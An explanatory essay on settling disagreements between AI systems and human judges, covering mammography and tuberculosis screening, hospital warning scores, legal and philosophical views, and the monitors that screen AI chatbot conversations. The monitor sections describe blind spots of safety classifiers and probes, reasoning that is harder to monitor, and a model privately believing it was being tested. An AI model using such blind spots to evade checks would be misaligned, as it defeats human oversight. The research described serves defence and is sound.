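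### The safety net in German screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each case, radiologists chose between their usual software and a viewer with an AI system from the company Vara, whose staff took part in the research.

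The viewer labelled the least suspicious cases as normal before anyone read them. For the most suspicious 1.5% or so, it showed nothing until the radiologist had reached a verdict. If the radiologist had found nothing, a "safety net" alert then marked the suspicious area and asked for a second look. The radiologist could accept or reject the alert. If they accepted it, the case went to the consensus conference, which made the final decision.

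Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the safety net triggered 3,959 times and the alert appeared in 2,233 cases. Radiologists changed their verdict in 1,077 of these cases, or 48%. The consensus conference recalled 541 of the women, 204 of whom had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist could have flagged some of them independently.

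In other disagreements, the AI system labelled a case normal but a radiologist sent it to the conference.

| | AI flags, radiologist had cleared | AI labels normal, radiologist flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 2,233 | 8,032 |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Cancers as a share of cases | 9.1% | 0.25% |

Both percentages are minimums because they count only cancers that doctors later found. A lone flag from the AI system was over 30 times as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis as a lone flag from a radiologist. Yet a radiologist's flag goes to the conference automatically, while the AI system's flag goes only if a radiologist agrees.

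Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the cases labelled normal. That screening would have missed the 20 cancers in the right-hand column. The estimated gain in cancer detection over ordinary screening would have fallen from 17.6% to 16.7%, but recalls would have been 15% lower than in ordinary screening, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer cases to read. Following the AI system whenever it cleared a case would thus have done little harm by these measures, though a health service might still refuse to accept 20 avoidable misses.

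### What PRAIM could not show without random assignment

Doctors found an estimated 17.6% more cancers with the AI viewer, 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 without it. The recall rate was about the same in both groups. But the groups were not randomized, and the radiologists' choices distorted the comparison. Some used the AI viewer to read the cases the AI had labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that software had better tools for difficult cases. The women in the AI group were therefore less likely to have cancer to begin with.

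Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to correct for this, giving the most weight to cases that were about equally likely to end up in either group. Before the correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the estimated gain comes from the correction. Its direction makes sense, and a check with a made-up intervention showed almost no effect, as it should. But the correction can only account for differences that the researchers identified and recorded.

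A randomised trial avoids this problem. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review, describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the standard group, with no significant increase in false positives. This makes a real gain in PRAIM more plausible. But MASAI used AI to decide which cases needed one reader and which needed two, so it tested a whole workflow rather than a rule for handling disagreements. To test the safety net itself, researchers would have to hide a random half of the alerts and follow both groups of women.

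Random assignment alone would not show whether finding more cancers helps the women. Much of the estimated gain in PRAIM came from cancers confined to the milk ducts, whose detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Some of these cancers would never have caused harm. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years. The follow-up should also show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

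### Correct flags that arbitrators dismissed

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres and replaced the second human reader with an AI system made by Google. Whenever a centre's rules called for arbitration, pairs of experienced readers reviewed the case as they would at work. Because the mammograms were old, the researchers already knew which women had developed cancer in the 39 months after screening.

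The AI system often flagged cancers that the original readers had missed. Some of these caused symptoms before the next screening, and others were found at that screening three years later. The table shows the share of these later-detected cancers that at least one of the two readers flagged, and the share still flagged after arbitration.

| Later cancers | Two people: before → after arbitration | Person and AI: before → after arbitration |
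| --- | --- | --- |
| Symptoms between screenings | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| Found at the next screening | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |

Arbitration removed most of the AI system's advantage. The final detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 women with the AI system and 7.6 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) had simulated the same replacement with the same version of the AI system and estimated that detection would rise by 17.7%. The two studies used different samples, but a simulation can't fully predict how arbitrators will treat a flag from an AI system.

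Arbitrators dismissed 93 of the AI system's correct flags, including 80 for cancers diagnosed later, and 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms. About 3.9% of the dismissed flags were correct, which happens to match the share for A's lone flags in the running example. Recalling all the women whose flags were dismissed would be worthwhile only if missing a cancer at this stage were at least 25 times as bad as a needless recall. Many people would accept that ratio, so the arbitrators may have dismissed too many flags, even though 96% of their dismissals were correct.

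Some of the correct flags were correct only by luck. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of those, the AI system had marked the wrong area, so an arbitrator who looked there and found nothing was right about that area. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer. In the remaining 24, it had marked both right and wrong areas or missed a second cancer. If the 36 misplaced flags count as false alarms, the break-even ratio rises from 25 to about 41.

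The arbitrators often had earlier mammograms to compare, which the AI system did not analyse. Such extra information can justify overruling a formula, but earlier images were available in 75% of the wrongly dismissed cases, compared with about half of all the cases that went to arbitration in the AI group. Warren and colleagues suggest that arbitrators may have relied too heavily on the fact that an area unchanged for three years is usually harmless, but they could not test this explanation. They also suggest that readers could not see why the AI system had recommended a recall. It displayed neither a confidence score nor the type of abnormality it had detected.

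### A live review of lone AI flags

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested a different rule on 10,889 women in Aberdeen, in a study called GEMINI. Two people read each mammogram without seeing the AI system's verdict, and arbitration took place as usual. If the AI system recommended a recall and the people had decided against one, two or three readers reviewed the case again with the AI system's marks. These readers had the last word.

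They reviewed 1,345 such cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. In four of the 11, arbitrators had already looked at the case during routine reading and decided against a recall, so the AI system's flag led people to reverse that decision. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported that a similar extra review in live screening found additional cancers.

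Only 0.8% of the lone flags in Aberdeen led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with at least 9.1% of the alerts shown in PRAIM. One reason is that PRAIM's safety net was set to fire on about 1.5% of cases, while the AI system in Aberdeen recommended recalling 14.6%. Another is that two people had already cleared each case in Aberdeen, whereas a PRAIM alert appeared as soon as one reader had cleared the case. About 1.1% of all the women in the Aberdeen study had cancer, so the known cancer rate among women with a lone flag was no higher than average. The same was true of B's lone flags in the running example.

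Of the extra reviews, 63% took no more than 30 seconds. In just over half of the cases they dismissed, readers said nothing had changed since an earlier mammogram. In another 30%, they judged the marked area benign. These reasons are specific enough for a later reviewer to check, but the three-year follow-up is not yet available. Warren and colleagues' results suggest that some of the 1,290 dismissed flags will turn out to have been early cancers.

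A stricter threshold would have reduced the extra reading from 6% of the routine workload to 4%, but would have missed one of the 11 cancers. De Vries and colleagues had set their thresholds using older data from the same hospital, in which the AI system flagged 13.0% of cases, compared with 14.6% in the study. The system's maker had recommended recalibrating it first, but there was no time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* likewise reports that a shift in the data required a new threshold when Google's system ran at 12 sites without affecting care.

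### Counting every disagreement

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) points out that real data on how often AI systems and people disagree are scarce. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (2025) is unusual because it gives enough figures to count all four combinations of AI and radiologist verdicts. The study ran an AI system on 93,319 chest X-rays that radiologists had read at local clinics in Yichang, China. There were 273 cases of tuberculosis.

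| Verdicts | X-rays | Tuberculosis | Share with tuberculosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both flag | 638 | 70 | 11.0% |
| AI flags, radiologist clears | 12,877 | 159 | 1.2% |
| AI clears, radiologist flags | 41 | 0 | 0% |
| Both clear | 79,763 | 44 | 0.06% |

The radiologists were more precise than the AI system, but they caught none of the 44 tuberculosis cases that it missed. If their errors had been independent of the AI system's, they would have caught about 11. Flagging every patient whom either one flags therefore adds 41 false alarms to the AI system's own without catching any more cases.

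The radiologists' verdicts are still useful for separating the patients whom both they and the AI system flag from those whom only the AI system flags. If a missed case is between about 8 and 80 times as bad as a needless follow-up, it makes sense to follow up only the patients whom both flag. Above that range, the clinics should follow up everyone the AI system flags. Below it, they should not follow up even the patients whom both flag.

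The study also considers having radiologists read only the X-rays that the AI system flags, which would cut their reading by 85.5%. They would find between 70 of the 273 cases, if they stuck to their original verdicts, and 229, if they accepted every correct flag. Apart from the time saved, the AI system's value therefore depends entirely on what radiologists do when they disagree with it.

### Hospital warning scores

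In the studies so far, the AI system was a strong reader, but hospitals can't assume this of every opaque system they buy. Many hospitals use early-warning scores to identify patients on ordinary wards who may soon need intensive care. One of the simplest is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for measurements such as breathing rate and blood pressure. A nurse can work it out without a computer and see which measurements raised it.

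Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, an opaque score from a large supplier of electronic health records. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (2021) notes that details of its structure and training are not public. Scores like these normally alert a nurse or doctor, who decides what to do.

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores over 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses in the north-eastern United States. An alert counted as correct if the patient was transferred to intensive care or died on the ward within 24 hours. The table covers NEWS and the three AI scores at a high-risk threshold, which the researchers set to give all four nearly the same false alarm rate.

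| Score | AUROC | Alerts that were correct | Deteriorating patients flagged | Typical warning time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eCART (AI) | 0.895 | 23.3% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS (readable) | 0.829 | 19.1% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index (AI) | 0.828 | 16.6% | 47.5% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index (AI) | 0.808 | 14.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |

The readable score did better than two of the three AI scores. The third, eCART, was clearly the best, though the paper lists AgileMD, the company behind eCART, as an author affiliation.

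Edelson and colleagues' figures show that NEWS deserves more weight than the Epic index when the two disagree, although the study did not examine disagreements between scores. At this threshold, each score raised an alert on 1.8% of readings, and more of the NEWS alerts were correct. Excluding the alerts that both scores raised removes the same number of alerts, and the same number of correct ones, from each. The two scores are then left with equal numbers of alerts, but more of the NEWS alerts are correct. A lone NEWS alert was therefore more likely to be correct than a lone Epic alert, however much the two scores' errors overlapped.

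Results also varied by site. By AUROC, the Rothman Index did slightly better than NEWS at three of the seven campuses, slightly worse at three and the same at one. NEWS did better than the Epic index at all seven, but Edelson and colleagues cite studies at two other university hospitals, using different definitions of deterioration, in which the Epic index appeared to do better. A hospital has to compare the scores on its own patients to know which one to follow when they disagree.

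Live scores are hard to evaluate because people act on them. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient recovers, the alert counts as a false alarm. Staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores during the study, while the researchers calculated NEWS and eCART afterwards. This could have made Epic and Rothman look worse than they were, though similar results at campuses with and without mobile alerts make that less likely.

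Accuracy doesn't guarantee that patients benefit, either. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) cites a review that found only one trial of early-warning scores that randomised individual patients. That trial showed no significant difference in transfers to intensive care. Most other studies compare outcomes before and after a hospital introduced a score, so they can't separate the score's effect from the effects of other changes.

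### How Anthropic combines two classifiers

AI companies have to settle disagreements between monitors within seconds and across millions of conversations, so they mostly do it without human review. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes a four-step system that screens conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

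1. A linear probe reads the model's activations in every conversation and keeps updating its score as the model writes its reply.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the reply goes out with no further check by this system.
3. If the score rises above the threshold, a separate classifier reads the conversation. Anthropic built this classifier by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model.
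4. The system combines the two scores and refuses the request if the result is too high.

The formula for the last step is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Both scores are on the log-odds scale, so this is a weighted version of the log-odds average described earlier. Neither monitor's score decides the result alone, and the more confident score has more influence. If the probe's score corresponds to a 95% chance of harm and the classifier's to 2%, the combined score corresponds to about 47%. If the classifier's score corresponds to 20% instead, the result is about 73%.

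Anthropic tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, running it alongside the live service. Out of every million requests, the probe sent about 55,000 (5.5%) to the classifier for a second check, and the system flagged 500 (0.05%) for refusal. So many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because its flag alone never blocks a request.

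In tests on about 7,000 conversations from people trying to get past the safeguards, the probe caught harmful replies nearly as well as the Haiku classifier but flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone, and weighting them equally was close to the best choice.

Two monitors of similar strength should get similar weights, but combining them may still not be worthwhile. Anthropic also combined the Haiku classifier with another external classifier about a third of its size, and the gain was modest. The probe's scores overlap less with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller classifier's do, so the probe probably picks up something the external classifiers miss. The researchers chose the weights on the same conversations they used to measure the result, so the measured gain is probably somewhat too large.

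When the probe flags a conversation and the classifier clears it, the combined score determines the outcome. The classifier is not run on conversations the probe clears, which are about 94.5% of traffic, so nobody learns whether it would have flagged them. Sending a random 1% of these conversations to the classifier would reveal some of the disagreements and increase the classifier's workload by only about 17%.

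Anthropic does not report how many of the flagged requests were actually harmful, so we can't tell from the refusal rate how many refusals were correct. A monitor with a lower refusal rate also isn't necessarily better. Two of Anthropic's earlier designs refused slightly less traffic, at 0.036% and 0.038%, but they used at least eight times as much compute and did worse in adversarial tests.

Both monitors are opaque. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from written rules, which people can read, but a refusal does not show which rule the request supposedly broke or which passage broke it. A reviewer settling a dispute between the two monitors would have to judge the conversation from scratch.

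### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are a particular problem because requests from people defending their own systems can look very similar. The researchers tested a two-threshold cascade that uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to a language model.

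| Probe score | Anthropic's system | Google's tested cascade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Release | Release |
| Intermediate | Combined score decides | Language model decides |
| Very high | Combined score decides | Flag |

Anthropic's system gives every flag from the probe a second check. Google's cascade accepts the probe's most confident flags without one, and when the probe's score is in the middle range, it uses the language model's decision instead of the probe's. Neither design gives the probe's low scores a second check.

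Google's cascade made fewer errors than either monitor alone when it sent about 8% of cases to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cheaper setting still did better than Gemini alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, and the error measure gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests, so a company more worried about misses might prefer different thresholds.

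Google has since put probes for detecting cyberattack requests into its public Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed this step, but they do not describe the rule the live system follows when a probe flags a request.

Like some of the hospital systems, their probes did well only on familiar data. Existing probes trained on short prompts did poorly on very long ones, where a harmful passage may be a tiny part of the text. New designs fixed much of this problem but did not greatly reduce how often attackers who adapt to the monitor succeed. A company that accepts such a probe's low scores without further checks therefore has to test the probe on the kinds of input its users send.

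### Monitors that turn internal activity into text

Anthropic's interpretability team is also trying to make a model's internal activity readable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that the team now concentrates on nearer-term safety work, partly because monitors that read a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

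As a result, when a monitor that reads the text clears something a probe has flagged, that is now a weaker reason to overrule the probe. The text monitor's own flags can still be as easy to check as before.

Tools that translate internal activity into text could make up for part of this loss. According to Lindsey, they already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. A company can therefore use them for additional warnings, but it shouldn't release an output that another monitor has flagged just because such a tool found nothing.

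*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one tool of this type, which consists of two language models. The first turns activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain useful information about the activations. However, training does not explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to understand.

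In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers backed up such findings with other methods. A clerk with only the tool's description couldn't check it, because nothing in the conversation would confirm or refute it. The description is readable, but it isn't transparent in the way a mismatched account number is. When it conflicts with another monitor, an investigator can use it to decide where to look, but not to settle the case.

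The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood. Early comparisons suggest that more readable monitors can be less accurate. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons, the small units that make up a model, to detect harmful text. They chose neurons partly by reading the passages that activated them most. These neurons generally outperformed keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

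## Whether reasons justify a loss of accuracy

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large project trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of records, a network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted risk factors. The researchers still chose logistic regression over the network.

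Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Another model in the project, made of readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept asthmatic patients alive.

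An accuracy score could not reveal this fault, because the asthmatic patients in the test records had also received intensive care. Most of them survived, so rating them as low-risk counted as correct.

The same thing could happen to monitor A. Suppose staff have always phoned new suppliers before paying them, and the calls have stopped nearly all fraud by new suppliers before any money was lost. If the training data count only payments that lost money as fraud, A will learn that new suppliers are safe, and it will score well on past payments. If the company then drops the calls because A rates these payments as low-risk, the frauds will succeed.

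The researchers assumed that the network had learned the asthma pattern too, although they couldn't look inside it to check. They could have fixed that fault, for instance by removing asthma from the data, but they were worried about faults nobody knew about. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

The formula had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight. It may still have had other faults. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer readable model on some of the same records, it also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, probably for the same reason. The researchers on the original project had not noticed either pattern, even though they had readable models. People can find a fault by reading a model only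 if the model has learned that fault and they look in the right place and recognize it as implausible.

Nobody compared patients' outcomes under the two models, so the case does not show that rejecting the network saved lives. Some patients might have died because the formula was less accurate. The case does show that a readable model can reveal a fault in the data even if it is not used to make decisions about patients. A company could likewise train a readable model on A's training data, search that model for suspicious patterns, and still use A to check payments.

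### How much accuracy readability costs

A transparent model is sometimes about as accurate as an opaque one. The newer model that Caruana and colleagues used draws a separate curve for each risk factor, adds a few charts for pairs of factors, and sums the results. Its AUROC on the pneumonia records was 0.858, slightly higher than the 0.846 and 0.849 of two methods too complicated to read. On the much larger task of predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it scored 0.783 and the best opaque method scored 0.784.

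In other cases the loss of accuracy is large. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) compared a neural network with a simple, readable formula that used the same predictors. The formula's R², the share of variation in asthma visits that a model explains, was 58% lower.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that better data and more careful modelling can usually close the accuracy gap between transparent and opaque models. Grote agrees that some of the apparent advantage of complex models comes from fitting a particular benchmark too closely, and would accept a somewhat lower score for a model that works reliably in different hospitals. But Grote doubts that a decision tree or a regression formula can replace the best deep networks at tasks such as reading medical images.

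Grote prefers hybrids, which build readable parts into a deep network. One such hybrid compares a suspicious area on a mammogram with typical examples that radiologists have marked. Its AUROC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91, and Grote notes that it is unclear how an unrestricted network would have done. Before a company accepts a loss of accuracy in order to get reasons, it should therefore find out whether a better readable monitor would remove most of the loss. In the running example, the gap between A's 95% sensitivity and B's 60% is far too large to dismiss as benchmark noise.

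### Tested reliability or an explanation

Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether good test results are enough to justify relying on an opaque system. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) defines two views. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output if the system has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, the clinician also needs an explanation of why the system produced that output. The views conflict only over systems that, like monitor A, have passed their tests but provide no explanation.

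Alex John London set out the Validation View in 2019 by comparing opaque systems with drugs. *The Deception of Certainty* (Funer, 2022) summarises the argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for many years without knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium. Theories that seemed to explain why a treatment worked have often turned out to be wrong, so careful trials are a better guide to whether it works.

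Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a related position. They would trust an opaque system on the basis of validation, checks of its robustness, its record of successes and failures in use, and expert knowledge. Grote thinks these are the right criteria but finds them too vague to apply, because they don't specify how accurate or robust a system has to be.

Grote's main objection to London is that drug trial results carry over to new places more reliably than tests of machine-learning systems do. One system outperformed eye specialists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting there was poor. A defender of the Validation View can accept this and ask for tests in every hospital. Counting the rejected images was enough to reveal the problem, and an explanation of the system's verdicts would not have fixed it. Grote also concedes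 that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to work well in new conditions.

A different weakness of the Explanation View is that many explanations are unfaithful. Grote describes an experiment that compared heat maps for trained and untrained image classifiers. The maps were often much the same, so they revealed little about what the trained classifiers had learned. Holm replies that a simplified explanation can still be useful, as the ideal gas law is, but accepts that explanation methods do not yet meet the standards of such well-tested models.

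Holm's stronger argument concerns the patient. Suppose an opaque system recommends a double mastectomy to treat a woman's cancer. She and her doctor should make the decision together, but the doctor can't tell her why the system recommends this over a less drastic treatment, and the system's record of accuracy doesn't explain it. Holm applies this argument only to decisions that doctors and patients should share, and accepts that tested accuracy may be enough for other decisions.

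Most of a payment monitor's decisions are of the other kind. The dental practice doesn't need a supplier's informed consent to delay a payment. The main value judgment is how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which the practice decides when it sets its threshold. Holm's argument would be stronger if a monitor blocked something a person badly needed, such as a welfare payment or an answer to a medical question.

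*Black-box assisted medical decisions* (Chan 2023) proposes a stricter rule. Unless a patient's situation is desperate, a doctor should use an opaque system only as a writer uses a spellchecker. The system flags a possible mistake, and the doctor acts on it only after confirming it independently. If the doctor still disagrees with the system after consulting a colleague, Chan thinks the doctor is justified in following their own judgment.

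Under this rule, the doctor can always give reasons but loses the warnings that only the system could have given. If the practice could confirm A's flags only through B's checks, Chan's rule would in effect require both monitors to flag. At a cost ratio of 100, requiring both flags costs nearly three times as much as following A.

### When people ignore the more accurate monitor

A less accurate system can produce better results if people are more willing to act on it. Suppose clerks have to approve every block, and they act on all of B's correct flags because they can check its reasons. B would then stop more frauds than A if the clerks ignored more than about 37% of A's correct flags. This could easily happen, since arbitration in the London screening study removed most of the AI system's advantage in spotting cancers early.

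The argument is a good reason to test a monitor together with the people who use it. Defenders of the Validation View can agree, and Grote credits London with insisting that tests should measure patients' health as well as diagnostic accuracy. The argument is a weaker reason to choose the less accurate monitor. A hospital may be able to train its staff to take correct warnings seriously, and a payments company can let A stop a payment without persuading anyone. Readable reasons can also do harm. In the skin-lesion experiment, members of the public followed wrong advice more often when it came with a written explanation.

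### Deferring to a better judge

Suppose a clerk knows that A is more accurate but has a reason to think it is wrong about a particular payment. The clerk could weigh A's verdict with the other evidence, or let it replace the clerk's own reasoning. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's verdict pre-empts a person's own reasons, meaning that it replaces them. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to beliefs.

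One argument for pre-emption is that it prevents double counting. If A's output already reflects the size of an invoice, a clerk who adds the size as a separate reason counts it twice. Another argument is that people who overrule a better judge whenever their own reasons seem stronger usually lower their accuracy. This happened to the clinicians who found too many exceptions to a formula.

The main objection is that someone who has set all other reasons aside can't recognise an obvious mistake. If A clears a payment of $1,180,000 for gloves and masks, the clerk should not ignore the amount. A's opacity also weakens the double-counting argument, because the clerk can't tell which facts A has already considered.

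Weighing avoids both extremes, as long as the clerk gives A's verdict its full weight. The table shows the likelihood ratio an additional reason needs to overturn A's verdict in the running example, assuming the reason is independent of A's errors. The right-hand column inverts the ratio because the reason there has to favour a genuine payment.

| Cost ratio | To stop a payment A has cleared | To release a payment A has flagged |
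| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 198 | 9.5 |
| 2,000 | 9.9 | 190 |

B's flag has a ratio of 12, and its clearance has an inverted ratio of 2.4. B's verdict can therefore overturn A's only in the lower left cell. Other reasons may be stronger. If the owner of the practice confirms by phone that the order is genuine, the strength of that evidence could well exceed 9.5. At a cost ratio of 100, pre-emption and weighing give the same result for every output B can produce, but only weighing lets the clerk take the phone call into account.

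### A colleague who cannot answer questions

Two doctors who disagree can ask for each other's reasons. They may find that one overlooked a test result, or that they agree on the facts but differ over what treatment should achieve. Funer argues that an opaque system doesn't allow this kind of questioning. A patient can question a doctor's reasons and judge whether the doctor deserves trust, but a reported accuracy rate gives the patient no reasons to question. Drawing on the philosopher Arnon Keren, Funer adds that only someone who responds to reasons can give another person a pre-emptive reason to believe something.

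Funer describes the resulting disagreement as a stalemate between a doctor's reasons and a system's accuracy. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, whom Funer quotes, also think a doctor in this position can do very little to work out whether the doctor or the system is right. Funer concludes that interpretability matters more when a decision depends more on a patient's values, and that opaque systems are more acceptable for narrowly medical questions.

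A company can partly resolve this stalemate by measuring how reliable the reasons given by B, the transparent monitor, have been. It can count how often B's flags turned out to be correct when A, the opaque monitor, disagreed, and compare the result with A's record in the same cases. It can trust A's verdicts as evidence without treating A as a person who responds to reasons, just as people trust a thermometer.

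A clerk can also probe an opaque classifier, to a limited extent, by changing the input. Grote describes explanations that test how small changes affect the output. If A gives a Sunday payment a score of 0.93, the clerk can resubmit the same details with Monday's date. A drop to 0.05 would suggest that the day was decisive, and the clerk may know that the practice often pays bills on Sundays. But the clerk has to think of the right change to try, and Grote warns that such explanations have reliability problems of their own.

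A system may also be better on average but worse on an identifiable group of cases. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) describes a hypothetical clinician and algorithm that judge pain from knee X-rays. The clinician is correct for 90% of white patients and 70% of Black patients, and the algorithm is correct for 70% and 90%. Grote and Keeling assume that averaging the two judgments would give 80% accuracy for both groups. If whichever judge was more confident decided each case, accuracy could reach about 90% for both groups, provided that the judges' confidence was well calibrated. The example shows why there may be no single answer to which judge is better.

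Grote and Keeling also discuss a proposal by Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel to treat an AI system as a second medical opinion. The doctor can proceed with confidence if the system agrees, but has to examine the case for and against each recommendation if it disagrees. With an opaque system, the doctor can examine only the reasons for their own recommendation, and may find them convincing because there are no opposing reasons to weigh against them.

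Another arrangement avoids this problem by giving the system a narrower task. The system lists plausible diagnoses and raises an alarm only if the doctor's diagnosis isn't on the list. A senior colleague can then review the case. Similarly, in the payment example, A could trigger a review by a second clerk when it strongly disagrees with the first, without anyone needing to know A's reasons.

### What students and patients prefer

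Surveys show strong support for following the doctor. *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* (McLennan, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 844 new medical students in Munich in October 2019. Of the 833 who answered, 82.5% agreed that the doctor's judgment should prevail if a doctor and a well-tested, accurate algorithm disagreed about treatment. Only 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. The students rated each option separately, and 30.5% also agreed that the patient should choose.

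In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues (2021) asked 229 patients awaiting scans at a hospital in Cologne a similar question about diagnosis. Of these, 66.8% said they would follow the doctor and 2.6% the AI, while 24.5% were undecided and the rest did not answer. The paper's headline figure of 96.2% for the doctor counts only patients who chose one or the other. Patients were less willing to accept AI for more serious diseases.

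These results are evidence of people's attitudes, not of who would be right. Neither question gave error rates for the doctor and the AI, so the answers don't show how much accuracy people would give up. They also don't show that people prefer doctors because doctors can give reasons, since people may value human contact or want someone to hold responsible. The students had just started their training, and both surveys predate today's AI systems. A hospital could still use such surveys to anticipate how often people will resist an AI system's advice.

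### Negligence and regulation

A doctor who overrules a more accurate system may have to defend that choice in court. Under the *Bolam* test, which English law has used since 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. Since the *Bolitho* case of 1997, that opinion must also withstand logical scrutiny.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that a system's better average record does not by itself oblige doctors to follow it, because a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor with a particular patient. Berz would recognise such a duty only if the system is lawful to use, suits the case and has been endorsed by a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, and if the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made its recommendation.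 A doctor who then departed from the recommendation would need to give a reason based on evidence.

The argument from averages is weaker than it seems, because doctors also rely on group statistics whenever they interpret a blood test, and a doctor who claims to be better than average needs evidence of that too. Berz's condition about understanding is also hard to apply, because the tools suggested for meeting it include heat maps like those that often failed to distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. A hospital could formally meet the condition with explanations that reveal little. Berz does give a good reason why the law should not simply reward accuracy, which is that a system with a better overall record can still do worse for a minority of patients.

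Following an AI system can also be negligent. Berz argues that a doctor may have to investigate further if an opaque verdict contradicts other signs or if a mistake would be grave. Records matter whether or not people follow the system. An English court looked more favourably on the evidence of a worker who sued because the employer had failed to take compulsory noise measurements. Berz expects that courts could treat missing records of AI-assisted decisions similarly. A company that relies on an opaque monitor therefore has a legal reason to keep the monitor's scores and inputs and to record how staff responded.

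A 2016 US statute exempts software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth, quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, requires that the software enable a clinician to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them. The FDA's current guidance is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that fails the criteria is still legal, but the FDA regulates it as a medical device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.

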